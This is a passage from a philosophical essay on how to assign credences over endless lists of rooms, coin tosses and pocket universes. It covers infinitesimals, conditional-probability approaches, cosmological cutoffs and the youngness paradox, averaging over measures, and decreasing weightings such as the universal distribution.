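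This changes very little in practice. If we round each credence to the nearest ordinary number, we get a finitely additive probability of de Finetti's kind. The woman still sells the ticket for 50 cents. When she finds a 7, she values the ticket at a dollar less an infinitesimal amount, so she buys it back for 99 cents.

The choice of K is also arbitrary, since nothing about the building determines it, and it can affect more than the infinitesimal part. Take the rooms whose numbers have an odd number of binary digits. They make up five of the first seven rooms (1 and 4 to 7), five of the first fifteen, and twenty-one of the first thirty-one. As one counts further, their share keeps swinging between about 1/3 and about 2/3. Her credence in being in such a room depends on where K falls in this cycle, so it may be close to 1/3, close to 2/3 or anywhere in between.

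Dorr's *The Eternal Coin* discusses a different objection, raised by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. In an endless series of fair coin tosses, "heads on every toss" and "heads on every toss after the first" seem to be events of the same kind, since each is an endless row of heads, so they should be equally likely. But the first event requires one more head, so it should also be half as likely as the second. If the second has probability p, then p = p/2, so p must be zero rather than infinitesimal.

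Dorr points out that the two events differ, because only one starts at the beginning of the series. The objection is harder to answer if the series has no beginning. Then "heads from today on" and "heads from tomorrow on" differ only in where they start, and a believer in infinitesimals must give the second twice the probability of the first. She may accept this, since the first requires one more toss to land heads. But then she can't also claim that infinitesimals respect all the symmetries of an infinite list.

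### Odds without unconditional credences

In ordinary probability theory, the probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. This ratio is undefined when B has probability zero. Alfréd Rényi and Karl Popper developed theories that take conditional probabilities as basic, so the probability of A given B can have a value even then.

Rényi's approach seems to suit the woman well. Given that she is in room 2 or room 7, she gives each a credence of one half, and given that she is in one of rooms 1 to 10, she gives each a tenth. If she learns from a reliable note that her number is at most 90, she can reason as she would in a building with ninety rooms. It doesn't require her to have any credence about her room until she learns something that limits her to a finite set.

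But then she has no credence about whether her room number is above 10, and few people in an infinite universe can expect a note that narrows their location to a finite list. Popper's approach defines probabilities given any condition, including the trivial condition that she is in the building. Her credences given that condition are the same as her unconditional credences, so each room again gets credence zero.

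Dorr's main example shows that equal odds within finite sets can also conflict with the fairness of a coin. Somebody tosses a fair coin every day, throughout an infinite past and an infinite future. You never get any evidence about the results. How confident should you be that it lands heads today, supposing that it lands heads on every later day?

If you suppose that the coin lands heads on all later days, you should be certain that it lands heads today, even though the independence of the tosses suggests a credence of 1/2. Leaving aside the case in which the coin always lands heads, there must be a last day of tails, followed by an endless run of heads. Today could be the last tails day, the first day of the run, the second day, and so on. Nothing in your evidence favours any of these positions, so you should have equal odds between any two. The last tails day then gets a tenth of your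 credence among the first ten positions and a thousandth among the first thousand. Within the whole infinite list it gets less than any positive fraction, which means zero. The coin lands heads today in every other position, and also in the case where it always lands heads.

To keep the answer at 1/2, you have to assign credence 1/2 to the last tails day, 1/4 to the first day of the run, 1/8 to the second, and so on. Dorr calls this a very dramatic departure from indifference. Most people would probably accept it, since chances seem a better guide than indifference.

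Dorr has another argument for certainty that doesn't use indifference. Suppose you regard "heads from today on" and "heads on every day before today" as equally likely. If the obvious answer is right, "heads from tomorrow on" is twice as likely as "heads from today on", because it needs one fewer head. "Heads on every day up to and including today" is half as likely as "heads on every day before today", because it needs one more. So "heads from tomorrow on" is four times as likely as "heads on every day up to and including today".

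Tomorrow, you will express the same two claims as "heads from today on" and "heads on every day before today". If you don't change your mind about the tosses, your odds between those two descriptions will have risen overnight from 1:1 to 4:1, and they will exceed a million to one after ten days. You will have learned nothing about the coin, so it is hard to see why the odds should change. If you instead keep them at 1:1, you change your mind about the same tosses each day, again without learning anything. Only the answer "certain" avoids both results.

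A defender of the obvious answer can say that the odds between an endless run in the past and one in the future have no precise value. Dorr replies that nobody has explained adequately how imprecise credences should guide decisions. He also considers accepting certainty and limiting deference to chance so that it excludes thoughts about "today". That limit would be hard to accept, because we apply known chances to today's events all the time.

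Treating each day as equally likely doesn't determine one set of conditional probabilities, even when the coin is fair. Dorr adds a gong that rings on exactly one day, with no day more likely than another. If one starts from the probabilities for the coin and then fits in the gong, the coin is certain to land heads on the day the gong rings, given heads on all later days. If one starts from the gong, the same conditional probability is 1/2. In both versions the coin is fair and seems independent of the gong.

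### Counting along the list

Another way to handle an infinite list is to count part of it, then a larger part, and see where the proportion settles. Of the rooms 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to any large number, about half are odd, so the woman gives a credence of 1/2 to being in an odd room. This answer depends on the order of counting. *Eternal inflation and its implications*, by the physicist Alan Guth, gives the example

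1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, ...

which always lists two odd numbers and then one even number. Every number appears exactly once, as before, but the proportion of odd numbers now settles at 2/3. Other orders give any proportion one likes.

Dorr and Arntzenius think this matters less than it seems. In one of their cases, black and white houses cover an infinite plane in a chessboard pattern, and each person is locked inside a house without knowing its colour. The natural credence in having a black house is 1/2. Counting the houses inside larger and larger circles gives this answer wherever the circles are centred. One can also list the houses so that black ones make up a third, but the list has to make longer and longer jumps across the plane, and the only reason to order it that way is to get that figure. They argue that if we may let simplicity guide our credences at all, we may use it to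 favour the circles.

One could invent a new measure of distance that makes the jumping list look like a series of circles. Dorr and Arntzenius reply that physics uses real distances, not invented ones. They add that any theory looks simple in a suitably invented vocabulary, so simplicity is useless to anyone who ignores the difference between natural and invented quantities.

That is a reasonable defence of 1/2 for the chessboard, but other cases have more than one simple way of counting. Suppose the builder hung the door numbers along the corridor in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, and so on. Half the rooms are odd if you count in numerical order, but two thirds are odd if you count along the corridor. Dorr and Arntzenius have a similar example with an endless road divided by a wall. Houses are 100 metres apart on the western side and 10 kilometres apart on the eastern side. Your credence in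 living on the western side is 100/101 if you count the houses within equal distances of the wall in both directions, and 1/2 if you count equal numbers of houses in both directions.

### Cutting off an infinite universe

Cosmologists face the same choice, and much more depends on it. According to the theory of *inflation*, space expanded extremely fast before the hot early period of our universe. An unstable high-energy state called a *false vacuum* drove this expansion. Where the false vacuum decays, it leaves a *pocket universe* with its own local big bang. In many models, the remaining false vacuum grows faster than it decays. Guth illustrates this with a region that triples in size while a third of it decays, which leaves two regions as large as the original. Repeating the process leaves four, then eight, and so on without end, producing infinitely many pocket universes.

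The fraction of pockets with some property is then infinity divided by infinity. To get a number, physicists use a *cutoff*, meaning they count only what lies inside a finite part of the universe and let that part grow. An obvious cutoff, counting pockets in the order they form, requires choosing how to divide the whole universe into moments, and different choices give different probabilities. This is because no pocket forms where a signal from another could have reached it, so relativity allows different observers to disagree about which of two pockets formed first.

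The most straightforward choice is to spread clocks through the false vacuum before any pocket forms, let each clock keep its own time, and stop the count when they all show the same late time. This leads to what Guth calls the *youngness paradox*.

Suppose the builder opens 2 rooms on the first day, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on, and everybody stays forever. Each occupant has exactly one first day and one second day, so counting person by person makes the two equally common. But a count that stops after ten days includes 2,046 first days and only 1,022 second days, because the people who arrived last haven't yet had a second day. Stopping later doesn't remove the gap, since the newest group is always the largest. A woman who knows that it is her first or second day should be 1/2 confident that it is her first if she counts person by person, and 2/3 confident if she counts all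 the days up to a cutoff and moves the cutoff ever later.

In Guth's universe, the number of pockets multiplies by about e^(10^37) every second. At any cutoff, nearly all pockets have therefore formed within the last tiny fraction of a second, and pockets as old as ours are extremely rare.

Guth applies this way of counting to other civilisations. Suppose a civilisation like ours needs at least a time t after the local big bang to develop. Since we exist, our pocket must be at least that old. If another civilisation in it were one second more advanced than ours, the pocket would have to be at least a second older than t. But younger pockets outnumber pockets that old by a factor of about e^(10^37). This way of counting therefore makes it almost certain that no civilisation in the visible universe is even one second ahead of us. Guth remarks that this might explain why nobody has detected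 alien signals, but he finds it more plausible that the method of counting is wrong.

Dorr and Arntzenius describe an even worse result. Younger pockets are hotter, so observers should expect to measure a background temperature far above 2.7 kelvin. Nearly all observers would be "Boltzmann babies", which form by chance in the heat just after a local big bang and burn to death almost at once. *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013) says that cutoffs that give such wrong predictions "go wrong by double exponentials", so none of their predictions deserves trust.

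Physicists have since found cutoffs that avoid the paradox. *Inflationary Cosmology after Planck 2013* (2014) traces the earlier method's error to comparing all processes at the same time, although some take longer than others to become steady. A version that corrects for this doesn't favour young pockets. Neither does the *scale-factor* cutoff, which follows each path through space until its surroundings have expanded by a fixed factor. *The Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2007) approaches the problem through measures that follow a single path through the universe instead of considering the whole universe at one moment.

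Another proposal, the *causal diamond* cutoff, counts only events in the future of an early point on a path and in the past of a late point on the same path. Another method first finds probabilities within each type of pocket and then weights each type, but at least some versions of it imply that almost all observers are ordinary Boltzmann brains in the cold far future. No single method has won general acceptance. *Self-Organised Localisation* (2021) still checked its model against two measures that avoid the youngness paradox.

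### Averaging over simple ways of counting

Dorr and Arntzenius don't think we have to find the one correct way of counting. They use the term *measure* for any rule, such as "the proportion inside ever larger circles", that gives each property a number between 0 and 1 and obeys the usual laws of probability. In their view, a reasonable person's credences before any evidence are an average over the simple measures, with simpler measures generally getting more weight. The calculation is the same as for the woman's mixture of locating rules.

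On the road with the wall, equal shares would give you a credence of about 75% that you live on the western side. In the corridor with rearranged doors, they would give the woman a credence of about 58% that she has an odd number. Dorr and Arntzenius reject the more permissive view that any one simple measure is as good as another, because we can change the examples until a property has a probability close to 1 on one measure and close to 0 on another. Someone who relied on only one measure would then treat an ordinary observation as overwhelming evidence against the whole description of the world.

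Evidence changes the shares, as it did in the mixture. Suppose you begin with half your confidence in the clock-based cutoff and half in the scale-factor cutoff. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the first gives our actual observations a probability of 10^(-30) and the second gives them 10^(-3). After updating, the clock-based cutoff has a share of about 10^(-27), which is small enough to ignore. A faulty measure therefore has almost no effect after updating, as long as some other simple measure makes our observations reasonably likely.

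This also answers an argument against eternal inflation. The physicist Paul Steinhardt objects that adding a measure to the theory is ad hoc and amounts to admitting that inflation alone predicts nothing. Dorr and Arntzenius reply that having several measures to choose from isn't evidence against an infinite universe, since we have no reason to expect a universe with only one simple way of counting its observers. Our observations would count against eternal inflation if every simple measure on it made them extremely improbable, but nobody has shown that.

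Some cosmologists write as if one measure were correct as a matter of fact. Max Tegmark, for instance, speaks of a measure "that nature subscribes to". Dorr and Arntzenius see no need for such a fact. If someone has credences about which measure is correct, we can delete those and keep the rest of her opinions. Her remaining credences are an average over simple measures, and astronomical evidence changes them in exactly the same way as before.

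Dorr and Arntzenius's proposal is the most workable of the four repairs, because it gives definite answers to questions physicists ask and explains how they can reject a bad cutoff without rejecting the theory. But it has the same weaknesses as the woman's mixture, and judging simplicity by program length would again make the answers depend on the universal machine. Simplicity also can't be the only test. "Living being or rock" is a simple definition of an observer, but under a measure based on it, nearly all observers would be rocks. Dorr and Arntzenius accept that they need some further restriction and leave its details for later work.

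Counting along a list also gives each individual room a credence of zero, whatever the order. Room 7 is one room in ten, then one in a thousand, then one in a million, so its proportion approaches zero. An average of such measures still gives room 7 a credence of zero. The woman can use these measures to bet on whether her number is odd, but not on any particular number. To give every room a positive credence, at least one measure in her average has to weight the rooms unequally.

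## Weights that decrease along an infinite list

If the woman gives every room of the endless building a positive credence, her credences cannot all be equal. At most ten rooms can have a credence of one tenth or more, because eleven would add up to more than 1. In general, for any positive number e, at most 1/e rooms can have a credence of e or more.

Only finitely many rooms have credences at or above any given positive level, so every room after the last of these falls below it. If her credences add up to 1, some finite group of rooms holds 99% of the total. De Finetti objected that countable additivity thus compels us to "assign practically the entire probability to some finite set of events, perhaps chosen arbitrarily" (quoted in Bartha 2004, *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*).

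The counting doesn't determine which rooms belong to the favoured group. Her credences could rise steadily over the first billion rooms and fall only after that. Any list of credences that adds up to 1 stays coherent if she assigns the same numbers to the rooms in a different order. For example, she could be 50% confident in room 7,000,000,000 instead of room 1 and still obey the rules of probability.

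Bartha reports an argument by Colin Howson and Peter Urbach that any actual way of picking a whole number would favour the early ones. But no process picked the woman's room, and Bartha points out that credences need not copy a bias whose direction is unknown. Someone who draws one of two coins, one with a 90% chance of heads and the other with a 90% chance of tails, should be 50% confident in heads, although she knows that her coin is biased. Similarly, for every process that favours room 3 over room 8, another favours room 8. This reasoning can support equal credences for any two rooms but not for all the rooms at once, because an average of lists that each add up to 1 also adds up to 1, and infinitely many equal weights can't. As Bartha says, the argument only replaces the dispute over how to weight the rooms with one over how to weight the processes.

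### Three schedules

A *schedule* here is a rule that assigns a weight to every room. The numbered-rooms model already has one, which gives weight 3^(-L) to each of the 2^(L-1) rooms whose numbers have L binary digits. The room with one digit has weight 1/3, the two rooms with two digits have 2/9 in total, the four with three digits have 4/27, and so on. These totals add up to exactly 1, so in the endless building the weights are already credences, with no rescaling. The rooms with more than L digits have a total weight of (2/3)^L.

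A second schedule gives room n a weight of 1/(n(n+1)), so the first three weights are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. Each weight equals 1/n − 1/(n+1), so the middle terms cancel and the first N weights add up to 1 − 1/(N+1). The whole list therefore adds up to 1, and the rooms beyond N have a total weight of 1/(N+1).

| | Numbered-rooms model | 1/(n(n+1)) |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in room 1 | 33% | 50% |
| Credence in room 7 | 3.7% | 1.8% |
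| Credence in the first ten rooms | 74% | 91% |
| Rooms needed to reach 99% | 2,877 | 99 |
| Credence left beyond room 1,000,000 | about 0.0003 | about 0.000001 |

Both schedules are simple, and they differ by a factor of about 300 over how much credence lies beyond room 1,000,000.

The third schedule is the universal distribution over whole numbers. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) considers machines that receive no input except coin tosses, so each machine has some probability of producing each possible output. Suppose we list all such machines and run machine i with probability 2^(-i). This mixture gives every room at least 2^(-i) times the probability that machine i gives it. If the machine for the 1/(n(n+1)) schedule is twentieth on the list, the mixture gives every room at least about a millionth of the weight that schedule gives it. *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev,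 2017) defines the universal distribution as the largest, up to a constant factor, of all the lists of weights that have a finite total and that a machine can approach from below. Levin proved that such a list exists.

These weights don't fall steadily, because some very large numbers have short programs. Room 2^1000, for example, outweighs most rooms whose numbers have only a hundred digits. As a result, the total weight beyond room N shrinks extremely slowly as N grows. Andreev asks how far along the list one must go before the remaining weight drops below 2^(-k). For the weights 1/(n(n+1)), room 2^k is far enough. For the universal distribution, the distance is a version of the *busy beaver* function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Tibor Radó introduced this function in 1962 to measure the largest output of a halting machine of a given size.

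According to *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013), a computable schedule can favour the front of the list as little as the universal distribution does. A machine can search for programs and, whenever it finds more weight for some room, give that weight to a new room at least as far along. The woman could then calculate the odds between any two rooms, but to turn the weights into credences she would have to divide by their total. *Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011) shows that a computable series converges this slowly only if its sum is random in the same technical sense as Chaitin's constant, and no algorithm can compute such a sum. If she does know the total, she can always find where the last millionth begins by adding up the rooms' weights until less than a millionth is missing. Any schedule that gives her computable credences must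 therefore favour the front of the list more strongly than the universal distribution does.

### A million rooms against infinitely many

Suppose the number of rooms the builder filled depended on a fair coin toss. If the coin landed heads, he filled rooms 1 to 1,000,000, and if it landed tails, he filled every room.

On SIA, the woman becomes certain that the coin landed tails, because there are infinitely many candidates if it did and only a million if it landed heads. If he had filled a trillion rooms after tails, she would have given heads a credence of one in a million. With infinitely many rooms, she gives heads zero credence, even though she might go outside and see the coin showing heads.

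SSA keeps heads at 50% while the door is shut. If she opens it and sees any room number up to 1,000,000, SSA would make her certain of heads, because each of those rooms has a one-in-a-million share of the occupants after heads and a share of zero after tails. If the coin had landed tails, a million people would wrongly become certain of heads this way.

In the numbered-rooms model, the first million rooms have a combined weight of about 0.99969 and the whole list has a weight of 1, so

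credence in tails = 1 / (1 + 0.99969) = about 0.50008.

Infinitely many extra people make almost no difference, because all of them together add only 0.0003.

The model also gives a credence when both worlds are infinite, where SIA has to compare infinity with infinity. Suppose tails fills every room and heads fills only the even ones. The even rooms have a combined weight of 1/3, so her credence in tails is 75%. If heads fills only the odd rooms instead, their weight is 2/3 and her credence in tails is 60%. The credences differ because room 1 is odd, even though the odd rooms would hold as many people as the even rooms, spaced just as far apart.

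The result for the million rooms has the same weakness. If the builder had responded to heads by filling rooms 1,000,001 to 2,000,000, the building would have held the same number of people, but her credence in tails would be 99.99%. A defender of the model could reply that the shortest programs would then count occupied rooms from the first one instead of using the door numbers. Counting this way would bring her credence back to 0.50008, but it would also give the all-rooms, odd-rooms and even-rooms buildings equal weight. The comparison between infinite worlds therefore depends entirely on which kind of program is shorter.

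### Equal in finite buildings, unequal in endless ones

The woman might try to keep equal credence for finite buildings and use a decreasing schedule only for endless ones. Her confidence that her number is 10 or lower would then be 10% in a building with 100 rooms, 0.1% in one with 10,000, and one in a hundred billion in one with a trillion. In an endless building, it would be 74% under the numbered-rooms model. Strangely, if she believed that the building had a trillion rooms and then learned that it never ended, she would conclude that she was probably very near the entrance.

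She would also have to know whether the building was finite or endless before she could compare two rooms. Suppose a reliable note tells her that she is in room 1 or room 7. In any finite building with both rooms filled, the odds are even. In the endless building, they are 9 to 1 for room 1. If, before reading the note, she thought a ten-room building and the endless one equally likely, the odds are about 3.2 to 1. How likely she is to be in room 1 therefore depends on whether the rooms go on forever, even though she knows she isn't in any of the distant ones.

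If she thinks that the ideal prior uses one fixed list of room weights for every building, as the numbered-rooms model does, then at some finite size she must already expect some rooms to have more weight than others. Otherwise, her expected share for room 7 would be 1/n whenever there are n rooms. As n grows, room 7's share among the first n rooms approaches its share of the whole list, so her expectation has to approach the share she expects room 7 to have in the endless building. That share would have to be zero, because 1/n approaches zero. The same reasoning would give every room an expected share of zero, which is impossible because the shares have to add up to 1.

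She can avoid this by supposing that the list changes with the building. In a finite building, a program can give every occupant an index of the same length, as Hutter did for the Earth. This is impossible in an endless building because there are only finitely many codes of any given length, so she has a reason to change methods when the list becomes infinite.

However, this reason is weaker in very large finite buildings. With a trillion rooms, a fixed-length index takes 40 bits for every room, including room 1. A program that uses shorter codes for smaller numbers can specify room 1 with far fewer bits, so it would contribute much more to that room's weight. Someone who bases her credences on program length should therefore expect equal weights to fail well before the building becomes infinite. She could also use the decreasing weights in every building, which removes the conflict but returns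 her credence that she is in room 1 to 45% when there are only ten rooms.

### Keeping the first rooms equal

A compromise gives all rooms up to some number N the same weight and lets the weights fall after that. For example:

weight of room n = 1 if n is at most N, and N(N+1)/(n(n+1)) if n is greater than N.

The first N rooms have a combined weight of N, and all the later rooms also have a combined weight of N. In the endless building, each of the first N rooms therefore gets a credence of 1/(2N), and the woman is 50% confident that her number is higher than N.

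This preserves most of the advantages of equal credence. In any building with at most N rooms, she treats all the rooms equally. If N is at least 7, the note about rooms 1 and 7 leaves her with even odds whether or not the building ends. She can now compare two rooms near the entrance without knowing what lies far down the corridor. Her credences also add up to 1, and no room gets zero.

The difficulty is choosing N. Nothing about the building marks the millionth room as the place where the weights should start to fall, but the choice can determine what she thinks about the coin. If each room's weight doesn't depend on which other rooms the builder fills, an endless building has the same total weight as 2N equally weighted rooms. For a million rooms against infinitely many, her credence in tails is then as follows.

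| N | Credence in tails |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 66.7% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 99.95% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 99.99995% |

A large N gives people in large buildings nearly equal weights, but it also favors large populations over small ones, as SIA does. If both populations in the presumptuous philosopher case are smaller than N, the philosopher's conclusion still follows in full. A small N avoids this by giving people unequal weights in buildings of moderate size. With N at 1,000, for instance, room 1 has about four times the weight of room 2,000.

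Averaging over the possible values of N doesn't avoid the arbitrary choice. There are infinitely many values, so the counting argument applies to them too. She has to put nearly all her confidence in some finite set of them, and her choice of that set is as arbitrary as her choice of a single N was. If she gives every value at least a little credence, each room also gets slightly more weight than the next. The differences among early rooms can be tiny, which may be good enough in practice, but their weights are no longer exactly equal.

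### Whether the favoured people are different

The strongest objection to all these schedules is that the people they favour are no different from the others. The occupants of rooms 1 and 7 are equally real and alike in every way that either could notice, so it is hard to see why the woman should be nine times as likely to be in room 1 just because its number is lower.

The complaint is no weaker if the weights measure how much an agent cares about each person. In the numbered-rooms model, an hour's headache in room 1 would matter more than an eight-hour headache in room 7. An agent can consistently care about people in this way, but most people would regard it as a prejudice.

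The reply is that ordinary probabilities cannot be equal across an infinite list. Anyone who assigns them to the occupants of the endless building favours some finite group, whether or not they use program length to do it. If it is irrational to favour some occupants without a real difference between them, nobody can rationally assign ordinary probabilities over an infinite list.

Bartha describes a betting argument for countable additivity. If the woman gives each room a credence of zero, she should be willing to give away, for every room, a ticket that pays $1 if she is in it. Exactly one of these tickets must win, so she is certain to lose $1. De Finetti wasn't persuaded. Howson (2008), in *De finetti, countable additivity, consistency and coherence*, explains that de Finetti thought countable additivity requires more than consistency can demand.

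Bartha accepts the betting argument but still treats the rooms as equal, much as Rényi does, by assigning odds between rooms and no credence to any single room. The woman will swap a room 2 ticket for a room 7 ticket, but she never sells a ticket on its own, so no set of bets can guarantee her a loss.

Even this kind of equality gives the numbering some influence. Bartha allows two kinds of rearrangement: shifting the whole list by a fixed number of places, and reordering finitely many rooms. He proves that these never lead to a contradiction. Allowing every relabelling would lead to one, so he concludes that probabilities over an infinite list depend on how its members are arranged as well as on who they are. A critic who insists that labels never matter therefore can't adopt his proposal either.

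The reply shows that some inequality is unavoidable, but it justifies much less than the numbered-rooms model contains. The counting argument doesn't require a factor of nine between rooms 1 and 7. With a large enough N, the woman can give the first trillion rooms equal weight and put all the inequality further along.

Making the weights decrease later in the list doesn't remove the problem. On the numbered-rooms model, every occupant is 99% confident that she is in one of the first 2,877 rooms, but only 2,877 occupants are right and infinitely many are wrong. Every other schedule that adds up to 1 also puts 99% of the weight on a finite group of rooms, so it also leads all but finitely many occupants to be confident of something false.

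In some infinite lists, there is good reason to favour the early positions. The philosopher Kevin Kelly objected that countable additivity makes us expect counterexamples too soon. Bartha discusses Kelly's example of someone who receives an endless series of reports, each a 1 or a 0, and wonders whether they will all be 1s. Suppose she gives a credence of one half to their all being 1s and spreads the other half over the possible positions n of the first 0, in proportion to 1/(n(n+1)). After 99 reports of 1, she will be 99% confident that a 0 will never come. Kelly thinks that such confidence needs a better basis than an axiom of probability.

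Bartha answers that the positions in this series aren't alike. The first 0 can be the hundredth report only if the previous 99 are all 1s, while it can be the first report whatever comes later. If the reports are independent and each has the same chance of being a 0, the first 0 is more likely to come at any given position than at the next, so the decrease follows from how the series works.

The woman has no reason of this kind, because being in room 100 doesn't require anything of the people in rooms 1 to 99. The only reason anyone has offered her for favouring room 1 is that short numbers make short programs. If she doesn't accept that as evidence about who she is, her schedule for the endless building is a convention she needs in order to have credences at all. She doesn't need one in the ten-room building, where equal credences add up to 1. The impossibility of equal credences over an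 infinite list therefore gives her no reason to be 45% confident that she is in room 1 of ten.
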